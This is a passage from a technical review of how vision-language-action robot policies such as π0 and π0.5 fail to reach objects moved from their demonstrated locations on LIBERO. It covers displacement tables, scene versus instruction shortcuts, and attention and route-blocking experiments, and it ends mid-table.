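*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested whether policies also repeat their movements when an object's weight changes rather than its location. The study made containers heavier in 23 LIBERO tasks and signalled the change through the instruction or the object's appearance. For example, a white mug went from 16.5 g to 186.1 g and looked full of coffee. Most of the six VLAs lifted the heavier object much as they had lifted the original, and their success fell. Three changed their movements, but in response to the new wording or appearance, and none slowed its lift for heavier objects as people do.

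Xu's result makes it more plausible that VLAs repeat learned movements in general, but it doesn't help estimate how often they return to an object's demonstrated location, because none of the objects had been moved.

### Real robots

All of the first-close counts come from simulated LIBERO scenes with one type of arm. Researchers testing real robots have mostly reported success rates, so how often policies return to the demonstrated location outside simulation still has to be inferred.

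In a typical comparison, *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) fine-tuned π0 on 30 demonstrations per task and tested it on putting a pepper, a carrot or an eggplant on a plate. π0 usually succeeded in the first 30 of 60 trials, when the table held only the plate and the requested vegetable. It succeeded much less often once other objects were present. The paper attributes this to a weak connection between language and action after so little fine-tuning.

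That explanation is reasonable, and it doesn't require the arm to return to the demonstrated location. A policy can grasp the only vegetable on the table without using its name, but it needs the name once others are added. An arm that always went to a fixed place would also have done poorly in the first 30 trials, unless the vegetables were in the same places as in the demonstrations.

The LIBERO-Plus experiment with cookies is more relevant, because success fell by half when the layout changed. But it had very few trials and there is no record of where the arm went, so it is weak evidence that policies on a real robot return to the demonstrated location.

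Other real-robot results show that VLAs can cope well with new object positions. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) placed two objects at random positions in the workspace of an inexpensive SO-101 arm. They demonstrated one skill on each object, such as rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 cm, and varied the objects' poses between demonstrations. π0.5 then performed both tasks almost perfectly with the objects again starting at random positions.

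An arm that went to one stored location per task could not have done this. The same policy, π0.5, returned to the demonstrated location in about 60% of the episodes on five Object tasks, so the model's return rate is not fixed. The rate depends at least partly on the fine-tuning demonstrations, which in LIBERO's Object suite barely vary the target's position.

π0.5 had trouble of another kind on the SO-101. When Tsagkas and colleagues exchanged the skills and asked it to rotate the banana, it failed, even though the demonstrations had covered both the rotation and the banana. The objects' positions had varied in training, but each skill had always gone with the same object.

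Varied positions do not guarantee success either, since π0.5 did poorly on Emukpere and colleagues' fully random table. Their task offered five objects to choose from, while Tsagkas and colleagues used two. The robots and training data also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered most.

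## How the failure changes with the distance the object is moved

π0.5 nearly always reaches an object moved less than 20 cm from its demonstrated location, and rarely reaches one moved more than 30 cm. The distance at which it starts to fail varies with the object and with where on the table it stands. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA already miss almost every time at 13 to 19 cm.

### How large an error a controller without a camera can tolerate

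Because the lookup controller uses no image, it shows how much displacement a policy could survive without sight. Allada and colleagues shifted its grasping point by up to 8 cm on two Object tasks and ran ten episodes at each distance:

| Shift | Successes, BBQ sauce | Successes, alphabet soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 10 | 6 |
| 1 cm | 9 | 5 |
| 2 cm | 5 | 4 |
| 4 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 8 cm | 0 | 0 |

Allada and colleagues moved the lookup controller's grasping point instead of the object, which creates the same gap between gripper and object. The samples are small. After correction for multiple comparisons, the drop in success at 4 cm is statistically significant for the BBQ sauce (p = 0.008) but not for the soup (p = 0.125), where the controller often failed even without a shift. They don't name a safe distance, because the BBQ sauce task had one fewer success at 1 cm. The results at larger distances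 matter more for comparison with VLAs. The controller failed in all 20 episodes with a 4 cm error, so a policy that succeeds at 10 or 15 cm is probably doing something the controller can't.

A policy that receives images doesn't necessarily do much better. *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026) tested four policies built on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is small for a VLA. Each policy ran 20 episodes at each distance, with the object moved diagonally across the table. At 5 cm, no policy succeeded more than three times, and at 10 cm none succeeded at all. By the paper's measure, the arm reached the object in 70–85% of episodes when the object hadn't been moved, 15–55% at 5 cm and 5–10% at 10 cm. The paper notes that the arm's closest distance to the object can't show whether a failure came from a memorised layout or another failure of control. These policies also missed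 the object fairly often when it hadn't been moved, so they are a poor guide to how π0.5 behaves at the same distances.

### Six policies in the Goal suite

Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle in the Goal suite to six new places each and left the old places empty. They ran ten episodes per scene. With the objects at their demonstrated locations, all six policies reached them every time. Each cell gives the reach rate, then the success rate, in percent:

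| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 / 47.5 | 55 / 57.5 | 24 / 6 |
| π0-FAST | 80 / 17.5 | 50 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| π0 | 42.5 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| TurboVLA | 2.5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The shortest displacement here is 12.9 cm, about three times the error at which the lookup controller stopped succeeding. The three π policies often reached the object anyway, so they must have used the camera images to correct their movements.

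The measure attributes each gripper closure to the nearest object, so an arm that returned to the empty old location might get credit for a bowl 13 cm away. This is unlikely because OpenVLA-OFT had a reach rate of 5% in the same scenes, and such a miscount would have made its rate high.

As the object is moved farther, the success rate falls less steadily than the rate of reaching the object. π0.5 completed more tasks at 20–30 cm than at under 20 cm, because of two scenes in which the cream cheese was moved 14.5 and 18.8 cm. It reached the cream cheese in all 20 episodes of those scenes but never completed the task. In the other two scenes under 20 cm, it completed 19 of 20 episodes. Other policies sometimes completed the task in the two difficult scenes, so it is possible there.

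When the wine bottle was moved more than 30 cm, π0.5 reached it in 18 of 50 episodes but never finished the task, so finding the object was only part of the problem. The policy's six successes beyond 30 cm all came from one scene, in which the bowl was moved 31.1 cm.

### Distance or place on the table

The percentages for the Goal suite come from only 18 scenes: four in which the object was moved less than 20 cm, four at 20–30 cm and ten beyond that. In 13 of the 18, π0.5 reached the object either every time or never. Its 55% at 20–30 cm comes from two scenes in which it always reached the bowl, one in which it reached the bowl in two of ten episodes, and one in which it never reached the cream cheese. A different choice of four scenes could easily have given 20% or 90%.

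Distance is also mixed up with place and object. The same six places served for all three objects, so the scenes can be sorted by place. This table gives π0.5's reaches out of ten, with each row running from the shortest displacement to the longest:

| Place | Shortest | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cream cheese, 12.9 cm: 10 | Bowl, 26.5 cm: 10 | Bottle, 35.3 cm: 7 |
| B | Cream cheese, 14.5 cm: 10 | Bowl, 23.7 cm: 10 | Bottle, 35.0 cm: 4 |
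| C | Cream cheese, 18.8 cm: 10 | Bowl, 31.1 cm: 6 | Bottle, 41.5 cm: 7 |
| D | Bottle, 15.1 cm: 10 | Bowl, 22.5 cm: 2 | Cream cheese, 26.9 cm: 0 |
| E | Cream cheese, 33.9 cm: 0 | Bottle, 41.5 cm: 0 | Bowl, 42.8 cm: 0 |
| F | Cream cheese, 42.0 cm: 0 | Bottle, 45.3 cm: 0 | Bowl, 47.5 cm: 0 |

At places A to D, the reach rate mostly falls as the displacement grows, which suggests that distance itself matters. The place clearly matters too. π0.5 reached the wine bottle in seven of ten episodes at one place 41.5 cm from its demonstrated location and in none at another place equally far away. It also did worse with the bowl at 22.5 cm than with the bottle at either of the two places about 35 cm away.

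The arm can reach places E and F. A version of π0.5 with further training reached the bowl in all ten episodes at E and in seven at F. The released policy may have trouble with that part of the table for reasons unrelated to displacement, such as the direction the arm would have to turn.

The other policies' failures don't increase steadily with distance either. π0-FAST reached the bottle in only two of ten episodes when it was moved 15.1 cm, but reached the bowl in nine of ten when it was moved 23.7 cm. π0 reached the cream cheese once when it was moved 12.9 cm and seven times when it was moved 14.5 cm.

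### The same place at two distances

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the Object suite separates distance from place much better. They put each of the ten groceries at six new places. Because the suite has two demonstrated locations, a new place can be close for five of the groceries and far for the other five. The table gives π0.5's reaches:

| New place | Soup, ketchup, butter, milk, pudding | Cream cheese, salad dressing, BBQ sauce, tomato sauce, orange juice |
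|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 cm: 50 of 50 | 32 cm: 0 of 50 |
| 2 | 13 cm: 50 of 50 | 27 cm: 7 of 50 |
| 3 | 17 cm: 43 of 50 | 39 cm: 0 of 50 |
| 4 | 33 cm: 0 of 50 | 11–12 cm: 36 of 50 |
| 5 | 42–43 cm: 0 of 46 | 25 cm: 3 of 43 |
| 6 | 47 cm: 0 of 50 | 27 cm: 6 of 50 |

At place 1, π0.5 reached the soup, ketchup, butter, milk and pudding every time but never reached the other five groceries. At place 4, it usually reached those five but never reached the first set. The sets differ in how far each place is from the objects' own demonstrated locations, which is the best evidence that displacement causes the failure. Neither the place nor the objects alone can explain the results, because π0.5 could reach both places and both sets of objects.

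Altogether, π0.5 reached the object in 179 of 200 episodes when it was moved less than 20 cm, 16 of 143 at 20–30 cm, and 0 of 246 beyond 30 cm. The drop in reaches looks abrupt, but the tests included no distances between 17 and 25 cm, so it could be gradual within that gap. Two objects, the tomato sauce and the cream cheese, account for 15 of the 16 reaches at 20–30 cm.

Fewer episodes succeeded, with 105, 8 and 0 successes respectively. In the group under 20 cm, success depended heavily on the object. π0.5 reached for the butter, pudding or cream cheese 64 times and succeeded 62 times. It reached for the other seven groceries 115 times and succeeded only 43 times. The first three are low boxes and the rest are cans, bottles and cartons, so perhaps taller objects are easier to knock over or harder to grip after an unfamiliar approach.

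π0.5 coped with longer displacements in the Goal suite than in the Object suite, with reach rates of 55% and 11% at 20–30 cm. The mean placement radius is about a centimetre larger in Goal, but that seems too small to explain the difference on its own. The choice of places probably contributed.

### The missing unit in LIBERO-PRO's curve

Zhou and colleagues published an earlier curve of success against displacement. Success falls to zero beyond 0.2 "units" for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5. Zhou and colleagues describe the displacements as small offsets but don't state the unit, even in the instructions they distribute with the benchmark. The instructions list five levels, from 0.1 to 0.5, along each of two axes in the Object suite.

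The unit is most likely the metre, which LIBERO's task files use for positions. A much smaller unit would contradict other results. If 0.4 meant 4 cm, for example, π0.5 should fail at any greater distance, but *RageVLA* reports 91% success at 7 cm, and Ide and colleagues measured 89.5% at 4 to 12 cm.

Reading the labels as metres doesn't fit the evidence perfectly. The 7 cm displacement in *RageVLA* comes from the same graded test but isn't a multiple of 10 cm. Also, π0.5 succeeds up to about 0.4 on the curve, but it never succeeded beyond 30 cm in Zhang and colleagues' Object scenes. Both mismatches would shrink if the labels somewhat overstate the real distances.

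If 0.2 means 20 cm, the offset is nearly the distance between the Object suite's two demonstrated locations, and four times the width of the region in which the task files allow the target to start. The curve then shows that OpenVLA and π0 fail after a large rearrangement, but not that they fail after a small one.

### π0.5 on one scale

π0.5 is the only policy with results across most of the range. These are its measurements in order of distance:

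| Displacement | Test | Reach | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | LIBERO-PRO's graded test, run by *RageVLA* | Not measured | 91% |
| 4–12 cm | Object tasks, Ide and colleagues | Not measured | 89.5% |
| 11–17 cm | Object, new places | 89.5% | 52.5% |
| 13–19 cm | Goal, new places | 100% | 47.5% |
| 18–38 cm | Position test, Object | 22% | 16.6% |
| 23–27 cm | Goal, new places | 55% | 57.5% |
| 25–27 cm | Object, new places | 11% | 5.6% |
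| 31–48 cm | Goal, new places | 24% | 6% |
| 32–47 cm | Object, new places | 0% | 0% |

Success seems to fall at shorter distances than reach does. However, part of the apparent drop at around 12 cm comes from the choice of positions. Ide and colleagues kept only positions where another VLA usually succeeded. Zhang and colleagues did not filter this way, and π0.5 succeeded in 53 of 100 episodes at their two positions 11 to 12 cm away.

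The Position test's low scores are partly explained by how far it moves the objects. In the Object suite, it moves the soup 17.9 cm, the ketchup 38.2 cm and the other eight groceries between 22.0 and 25.6 cm. Nine of the ten tasks therefore fall in the range where π0.5 usually fails, and none involves a short move. π0.5 would probably have scored much higher if the test had moved the objects 10 cm.

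The Position scores depend on more than distance, because the test also puts another object in the old place. π0.5 reached the soup in 42% of episodes after a swap over 17.9 cm, but in nine of ten when Zhang and colleagues placed it 17 cm away without a swap. The substitute object may have attracted the arm. The orange juice showed the opposite pattern, with π0.5 reaching it in 28% of episodes after a swap over 25.6 cm but in only one of 30 at 25 to 27 cm without one. Reach rates differ so much between scenes at almost the same distance that the table should not be read as a smooth curve.

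Very little is known about where the arm goes when the object is moved only a short distance. Below 11 cm, the results for the released VLAs are success rates, which don't distinguish a near miss from a reach to the demonstrated location. These short displacements matter most in a kitchen or warehouse, where objects shift by a few centimetres more often than by half a metre.

There is also no curve of return rate against distance. Zhang and colleagues counted returns in the Object suite's Position test, where five of the six policies returned in 93% to 99% of episodes, so their return rates must be nearly flat from about 18 to 38 cm. For the new places in Goal and Object, the published counts cover only reaches. π0.5's 246 misses beyond 30 cm could all be returns, or the arm could have closed somewhere else in some of them.

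Other benchmarks that move objects don't fill these gaps. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues sort the variants into five levels of difficulty by how many of four policies solved each one. A level-5 scene is one that all four failed, however far the target moved. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports success for each kind of change, not for each distance.

### Correcting the last part of a movement

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a VLA uses what it sees near the gripper to refine a movement, but not to choose a different destination. In their account, the instruction first sends the arm toward a familiar place, and the images then guide the final approach. This correction can bring the gripper to the soup when it is 11 cm from its old location. At 32 cm, the correction only helps the gripper close accurately on whatever is at the old location, if anything is there.

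The evidence comes from π0.5's attention, recorded at six moments in each of 1,378 episodes, with the groceries at their demonstrated locations and at the six new places. When the gripper was far from the requested object, the part of the network that produces movements drew less information from the image patches that showed the object, especially those from the wrist camera. Attention from the object's name to its patches in the main image stayed high at all distances. π0.5 therefore seems to locate distant objects, but an object's location has less influence on the movement when the gripper is far away.

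This account fits the episodes in which π0.5 followed Chen and colleagues' displaced substitute, correcting toward a nearby object even though it was the wrong one. It also fits π0 and π0-FAST, because a local correction doesn't require identifying which object has the requested name. Both policies reached some objects moved less than 20 cm, even though their attention from the object's name doesn't reliably follow a moved object.

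Policies sometimes correct their reach after a failed grasp. When the cream cheese was moved 12.9 cm, π0 closed its gripper on it at the first attempt in only one of ten episodes but completed the task in three.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that, across six kinds of change during an episode, including moves of the object or its destination, the benefit of new images shrank by 26.6 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT but only 3.5 for π0.5. This indirectly supports the difference between the two policies in the Goal suite, where π0.5 corrected for displacements that OpenVLA-OFT did not.

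It is unclear why OpenVLA-OFT corrects so little. It has a wrist camera, so a close-up view alone does not ensure good corrections. It also received new images less often than the π policies in these tests, which might have made its corrections worse. But less frequent images can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5 still did well at 4 to 12 cm when Ide and colleagues had it make ten movements between images.

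This explanation is plausible but unproven. A distant object that receives little attention may still influence the movement. The gripper also starts every episode at a distance from the object, even in the original scenes, where π0.5 nearly always succeeds. Low attention at a distance is therefore normal, and it leads to failure only if something else has sent the arm the wrong way.

Counting reaches also doesn't reveal when the arm turned. π0.5 may head for the old location and swerve at the end, as the account predicts, or it may head for a nearby object from the start. The gripper's path would distinguish the two, because a late swerve would leave a bend close to the old location, at about the same distance from it whether the object had moved 11 cm or 17 cm.

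The arm itself does not seem to cause the limit at longer distances. When Zhang and colleagues added a push toward the object's true position and weakened the instruction's direct influence, π0.5 reached 81% of the Goal objects more than 30 cm away but completed only 18% of the tasks.

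## What sends the arm to the old location

Different policies return to the demonstrated location for different reasons. When OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA see a familiar arrangement of objects, they make the usual movement for that arrangement, regardless of the instruction. π0 and π0-FAST use the instruction, but they reach for the place where the requested object stood in its own demonstrations. π0.5 often does the same, even when it seems able to locate the moved object in the image.

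### Separating the scene from the instruction

The scene can trigger a familiar movement (a scene shortcut), and so can the instruction (an instruction shortcut). A policy may also have lost the visual grounding that its vision-language model once had. That loss would explain why the arm misses the moved object, but not why it reaches for the old location. Even a policy with good grounding could follow a shortcut.

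The Position test can't tell the two shortcuts apart, because both lead to the same place. In their paired test, Zhang and colleagues left the scene alone and asked for a different object in it, so each explanation predicts a different destination:

| What guides the arm | Position test | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Requested object's demonstrated location | Location used in the scene's usual task |
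| The instruction | Requested object's demonstrated location | Requested object's demonstrated location |
| The object's position in the image | Requested object | Requested object |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA went to the scene's usual place. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the newly requested object's demonstrated location.

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 therefore behave almost identically in the Position test but in opposite ways in this one. This test is strong evidence that both shortcuts exist, but it covers only five pairs of scene and request, so it is weaker evidence of how often each policy would follow one or the other in new scenes.

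### Blank, random and mismatched instructions

Experiments that remove the instruction support the same conclusion. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the original one. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, masked π0's instruction on the same suite, and success fell from 98% to 11%. π0 apparently needs the instruction to choose a movement, even when the scene alone would be enough to identify the task.

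π0.5 falls somewhere in between. Jiang and colleagues replaced its instruction with an unrelated random sentence, and it still completed 64.9% of Object episodes. On the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene, it completed only 11.7%. The scene can evidently trigger the usual task in π0.5 when the instruction is no help.

Li also tested instructions that named the wrong object, using "pick up the cream cheese" for the five Object tasks with their target in the centre of the scene and "pick up the alphabet soup" for the five with their target at the top right. OpenVLA-OFT still put the scene's usual object in the basket in 99% of episodes, π0 in 94%, UniVLA in 90% and π0-FAST in 86%. In four of the eight mismatched tasks, the object named in the instruction was also on the table. π0 failed in only six of 100 episodes, so it must have chosen the usual object instead of the named one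 in at least 34 of the 40 episodes from those four tasks.

This is good evidence against visual grounding in these policies, but it doesn't show which of the two shortcuts they use. The named object and the scene's usual object have the same demonstrated location, so an arm that followed either the scene or the instruction would succeed. Li also moved the targets to other places, and all four policies scored zero. Li writes that the arm went to the old location and picked up whatever was there, but doesn't say how often.

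### A conflicting result for π0.5

Jiang and colleagues also kept the scenes and changed the requested object, but their results for π0.5 look quite different from those of the paired test. They tested π0.5, another VLA called GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as movements. They counted committed approaches to each object:

| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Scene's usual object |
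|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Object suite | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Object suite | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Object suite | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Object suite | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In the paired test, π0.5 went to the scene's usual place in only 18% of episodes. Part of the difference comes from the choice of requests. In each of the ten scenes, Jiang and colleagues asked for each of the five groceries other than the usual one. Two of those five always share a demonstrated location with the usual object, so for those two requests both shortcuts send the arm to the same place.

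That overlap covers 40% of the requests. If π0.5 had behaved in the other 60% as it did in the paired test, it would have approached the usual object in roughly half of all trials:

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 18% ≈ 51%

The measured figure is 86.5%, so something else must differ. The five pairs in the paired test may be unrepresentative, or the two groups may have used different checkpoints. For now, the claim that π0.5 mainly follows the instruction is less certain than the same claim about π0, which Jiang and colleagues did not test.

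The preference for a scene's usual object appeared in the real-robot trials as well as in simulation. The usual object had not moved in the real-robot trials, so they don't show whether the arm was going to the object or to its location.

### How the demonstrations affect which cue matters

Which shortcut a policy can learn depends on what identified the task in training. Chen and colleagues describe this with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the task T that remains once the instruction ℓ or the scene s is known:

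H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, either the scene or the instruction is enough to identify the task. In the Goal suite, the scene is consistent with all ten tasks, an uncertainty of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the right one.

π0.5's mistakes follow this pattern. In the 381 episodes that Chen and colleagues labelled, it repeated the scene's original task in 52% and performed another demonstrated task in 15%. The switches to another task were common on Goal. On Long, π0.5 usually kept to the original task. In one Goal episode, the instruction asked for a plate on the cabinet, and the arm put the bowl there.

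Fang and colleagues attributed the failures on LIBERO-CF to vision shortcuts, meaning that the scene prompts the policy to perform the familiar task. But their results suggest that the scene doesn't always determine what the policy does, since π0 touched the requested object more often than the original one in their spatial episodes. The scene's influence seems stronger in the benchmark's Object scenes, where π0.5 reached the requested object in only 7.4% of 500 episodes run by Zhang and colleagues. That low rate alone doesn't show which shortcut the policy used.

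### Attention from the object's name

To find out whether a policy can still locate the named object, Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the words of its name to the image. The attention weight wᵢⱼ sets how much information token i takes from token j:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

where sᵢⱼ is a score that the network computes. The weights for each token i add up to 1.

The main camera's image has 256 patches. If an object covers n of them and receives a share a of the name's attention to the image, its name attention is

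(a / n) ÷ (1 / 256)

A value of 1 means the object gets no more attention than an average part of the image. An object that covers four patches and receives 10% of the attention has a value of 6.4.

Zhang and colleagues moved nine objects to six new places each. They compared the attention that each object received under its own name with the attention that it received when the instruction named something else:

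| Policy | Own name | Another object's name |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

π0.5's attention depends on the name and follows the object. When the wine bottle moved, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. For the other eight objects, no more than 2% stayed at the demonstrated location. π0-FAST also gives an object about twice as much attention under its own name, but the amount is close to the image average. The other three policies hardly respond to the name at all.

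The difference appears before the LIBERO fine-tuning. All three π policies start from PaliGemma, whose name attention to a moved object is well above the image average. After robot pretraining, the π0.5 base model stays near that level, but the π0 and π0-FAST base models are below the average. π0.5 is still far ahead after all three are fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Robot pretraining therefore seems to have weakened grounding in π0 and π0-FAST but not in π0.5, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the pretraining was responsible.

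A policy can attend to the requested object and still fail to reach it, which Zhang and colleagues call "Seeing Is Not Reaching". In the paired test, π0.5's name attention to the requested object was 4.5 times the image average, compared with 2.3 times for whatever stood at that object's demonstrated location. The arm still almost never reached the requested object.

π0.5 also grounds some object names better than others. In all ten frames examined with the objects moved by the Position test, the soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice each drew more attention under their own names than under any other object's name. The BBQ sauce did so in none of them. π0.5 may be unable to match that name to the bottle, which would make its failure with the sauce more like π0's.

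### Blocking the routes from instruction to movement

Attention shows that π0.5 has information about where the object is, but not whether that information affects the arm. To test this, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network while it controlled the robot.

π0.5 processes the images and the instruction together, and a separate set of action tokens then uses the result to produce movements. Since tokens exchange information only through attention, the instruction can influence the movement by two routes:

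- The image route: image tokens take information from the instruction, and action tokens take information from the image tokens.
- The direct route: action tokens take information from the instruction tokens.

To block a route, they set the relevant scores sᵢⱼ to minus infinity in every layer, which makes the weights zero. Blocking does not change the images or the instruction. With nothing blocked, the modified program produced exactly the same movements as the released policy. With the image route blocked, scrambling the words of the instruction no longer changed the image tokens, as expected.

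If π0.5 located the object but made no use of its position, blocking the image route would leave the number of reaches unchanged. If the direct route pulled the arm toward the old location, blocking it would increase reaches. Zhang and colleagues ran 200 episodes of five Object tasks from the Position test under each condition:

| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reaches | Returns | Other demonstrated location | Elsewhere | Successes |
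|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |

Blocking the image route eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 does use the object's position in the image. Blocking the direct route more than doubled reaches and nearly halved returns. The instruction therefore has two opposing effects, and the pull toward the old location is usually stronger. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave similar results, with 35 reaches when neither route was blocked, none when the image route was blocked and 71 when the direct route was blocked.

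The third row has more successes than reaches because the table uses the conservative count, which leaves out 40 reaches at the suite's other demonstrated location. When such reaches are included, blocking the direct route raises the number of reaches from 43 to 104.

The conflict appears only when the object has been moved. In the original scenes, π0.5 hardly depends on the direct route. It completed 196 of 200 episodes with that route blocked, the same number as with nothing blocked.

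In the last row of the table, both routes are blocked, so the instruction can't guide the arm. The gripper still closed at one of the suite's two demonstrated locations in 160 of 200 episodes, so the image alone must have sent it there. π0.5 therefore seems to rely partly on the scene shortcut too, which fits its results with random sentences.

Blocking only the words of the object's name eliminated all reaches on the image route but changed almost nothing on the direct route, where there were 30 reaches and 120 returns. The remembered location must therefore also reach the action tokens through the rest of the instruction. By the time the action tokens use words such as "pick up", those words probably already carry information about the object from its name.

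### Why π0 responds differently

Blocking the same routes does not help π0 find a moved object. With the direct route blocked, it returned to the demonstrated location in 198 of 200 episodes, about as often as with nothing blocked, and never reached the object.

Blocking the image route reduced π0's returns to 126, but nearly all the other episodes ended at the suite's other demonstrated location. Blocking both routes gave nearly the same result, with 128 returns. The direct route therefore seems to have little effect on where π0's arm goes, and any influence the instruction has probably passes through the image tokens. The image route carries useful information about the object's position in π0.5 but apparently carries a remembered location in π0.

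In a separate measurement that supports this, Zhang and colleagues changed only the object's name in the instruction and recorded how much each image token changed. In π0.5, the tokens for the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image. In π0, they changed only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much, so the name does affect π0's image tokens, but mostly in the wrong parts of the image.

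### Exchanging instructions inside the network

If the direct route carries a remembered location, feeding it a different instruction should send the arm somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two Position tasks, with 50 episodes per condition. The action tokens received one instruction, while the image tokens received the original instruction or none.

In the soup task, the arm returned to the soup's old location in 29 episodes when the action tokens received the soup instruction, but in only 9 when they received another object's instruction or none. Reaches rose from 21 to 41. In the orange juice task, giving the action tokens another object's instruction sent the arm to that object's demonstrated location in 16 episodes, compared with none without it. When the image tokens received no instruction, the arm went there in all 50 episodes if the action tokens received the other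 object's instruction, and in 30 if they received none.

These results show that the direct route can carry a location, but it doesn't always do so. Only one of the two instructions in each task had this effect.

Chen and colleagues replaced more of the network's internal state. At every query, they swapped the state that π0.5 had computed from the current images and instruction for one computed from another task's first image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 without the swap. It never completed the other task. The replacement state also contained information from an image of the other scene and kept π0.5 from using new images, so the experiment can't show that the instruction alone redirected the arm.

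In a narrower experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the image fixed and examined 45 Goal episodes in which the arm had performed the wrong demonstrated task. They computed π0.5's internal state for each of the ten Goal instructions and compared these states with the one in the failed episode. In 34 episodes, the closest match was the state for the task the arm had performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 episodes. π0.5's state therefore contains information about which familiar task it will perform that the similarity of the wording doesn't account for.

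They then inserted each instruction's state for a single prediction. The predicted movement shifted toward the demonstrations of the inserted task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for other tasks (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Because the image didn't change, this is better evidence that the instruction selects the movement, although the arm never carried out these predictions in a full episode.

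In a similar experiment with π0, Li averaged the internal states of each task's instruction tokens over 20 demonstrations, then added the average back while the instruction was blank. Success on the Object suite rose from 28% to 94%. The instruction's internal state is evidently enough to make the policy carry out a whole familiar task.

In one test, a carton of orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in the demonstrations, and the bottle stood at the cream cheese's old location. When Li gave π0 the internal state and wording for moving the wine bottle, the arm picked up the juice. Four tasks of this kind succeeded in 85% of episodes on average. Li concluded that π0 treats an object's name as the name of a place.

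That conclusion fits π0's near-perfect return rate. However, Li computed the internal states from demonstrations in which the bottle was at its old location, so the states could contain the bottle's position in those images as well as a location that π0 associates with the word.

Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Swann and colleagues copied image tokens from one π0.5 run into another with a different instruction. This sometimes redirected the arm to the first run's target. The result agrees with the blocking experiments, in which useful information about the object's position traveled through the image tokens.

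### Where the accounts agree

Li calls the failure spatial overfitting, Chen and colleagues call it instruction-action binding, and Jiang and colleagues describe a gap between representation and control. They agree on the main finding that the policies contain information from the instruction, but a familiar behaviour often determines where the arm goes. Chen and colleagues also agree with Zhang and colleagues that the policy can use the camera to adjust a movement after choosing the wrong target.

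The main disagreement is over how much object information the policies retain. Li concluded that VLAs fail to learn true object understanding. This reasonably describes π0, but Li didn't test π0.5, whose reaches depend on locating the object by name. Jiang and colleagues show π0.5's attention staying on the tomato sauce when the instruction is for the BBQ sauce. They present this as a representative example, but the BBQ sauce is the object for which name-based attention also failed in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, so the example is poor evidence about the other groceries.

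Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the requested object from the internal states of the instruction tokens, and it was almost always right. The network therefore does not discard the request. However, the instruction names the object, so the classifier could succeed even if the network did not encode the object's location.

Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's instruction states group mainly by requested object before fine-tuning, but that afterwards the states in the middle layers group mainly by scene. One would expect this change if narrow demonstrations had tied each instruction to its usual scene, but they say it doesn't establish the cause of the failures.

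### What attention and blocking can't prove

Attention can stay almost the same while behaviour changes. When Zhang and colleagues blocked π0.5's direct route, reaches more than doubled, but the action tokens' attention to the moved object was only 1.04 times its usual value. Low average attention also doesn't prove that grounding is gone. The averages cover every layer and every attention head (the parallel units that compute attention within a layer), so they could hide a few heads that locate the object.

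Comparing the total contributions of instruction and image tokens can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues found that instruction tokens supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of the measured attention contribution to π0.5's movements on LIBERO, which they consider weak. But the two cameras supply 512 image tokens, while a short instruction has perhaps a dozen, so each instruction token contributes far more on average than each image token.

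Blocking experiments are better evidence of cause, but they put the network in a condition that was absent from its training. A drop in success may mean that the blocked information was necessary, or that the unfamiliar condition itself disrupted the network. Li's results varied widely with the blocking method. π0 scored 11% on Object with its instruction tokens masked and 28% with blank ones, although neither version contained any information about the task.

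Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, ran similar experiments in the original scenes, with 200 episodes per suite. They blocked the exchange between images and instruction in both directions, which is a broader cut than Zhang and colleagues' image-route block:

| Connections blocked in π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
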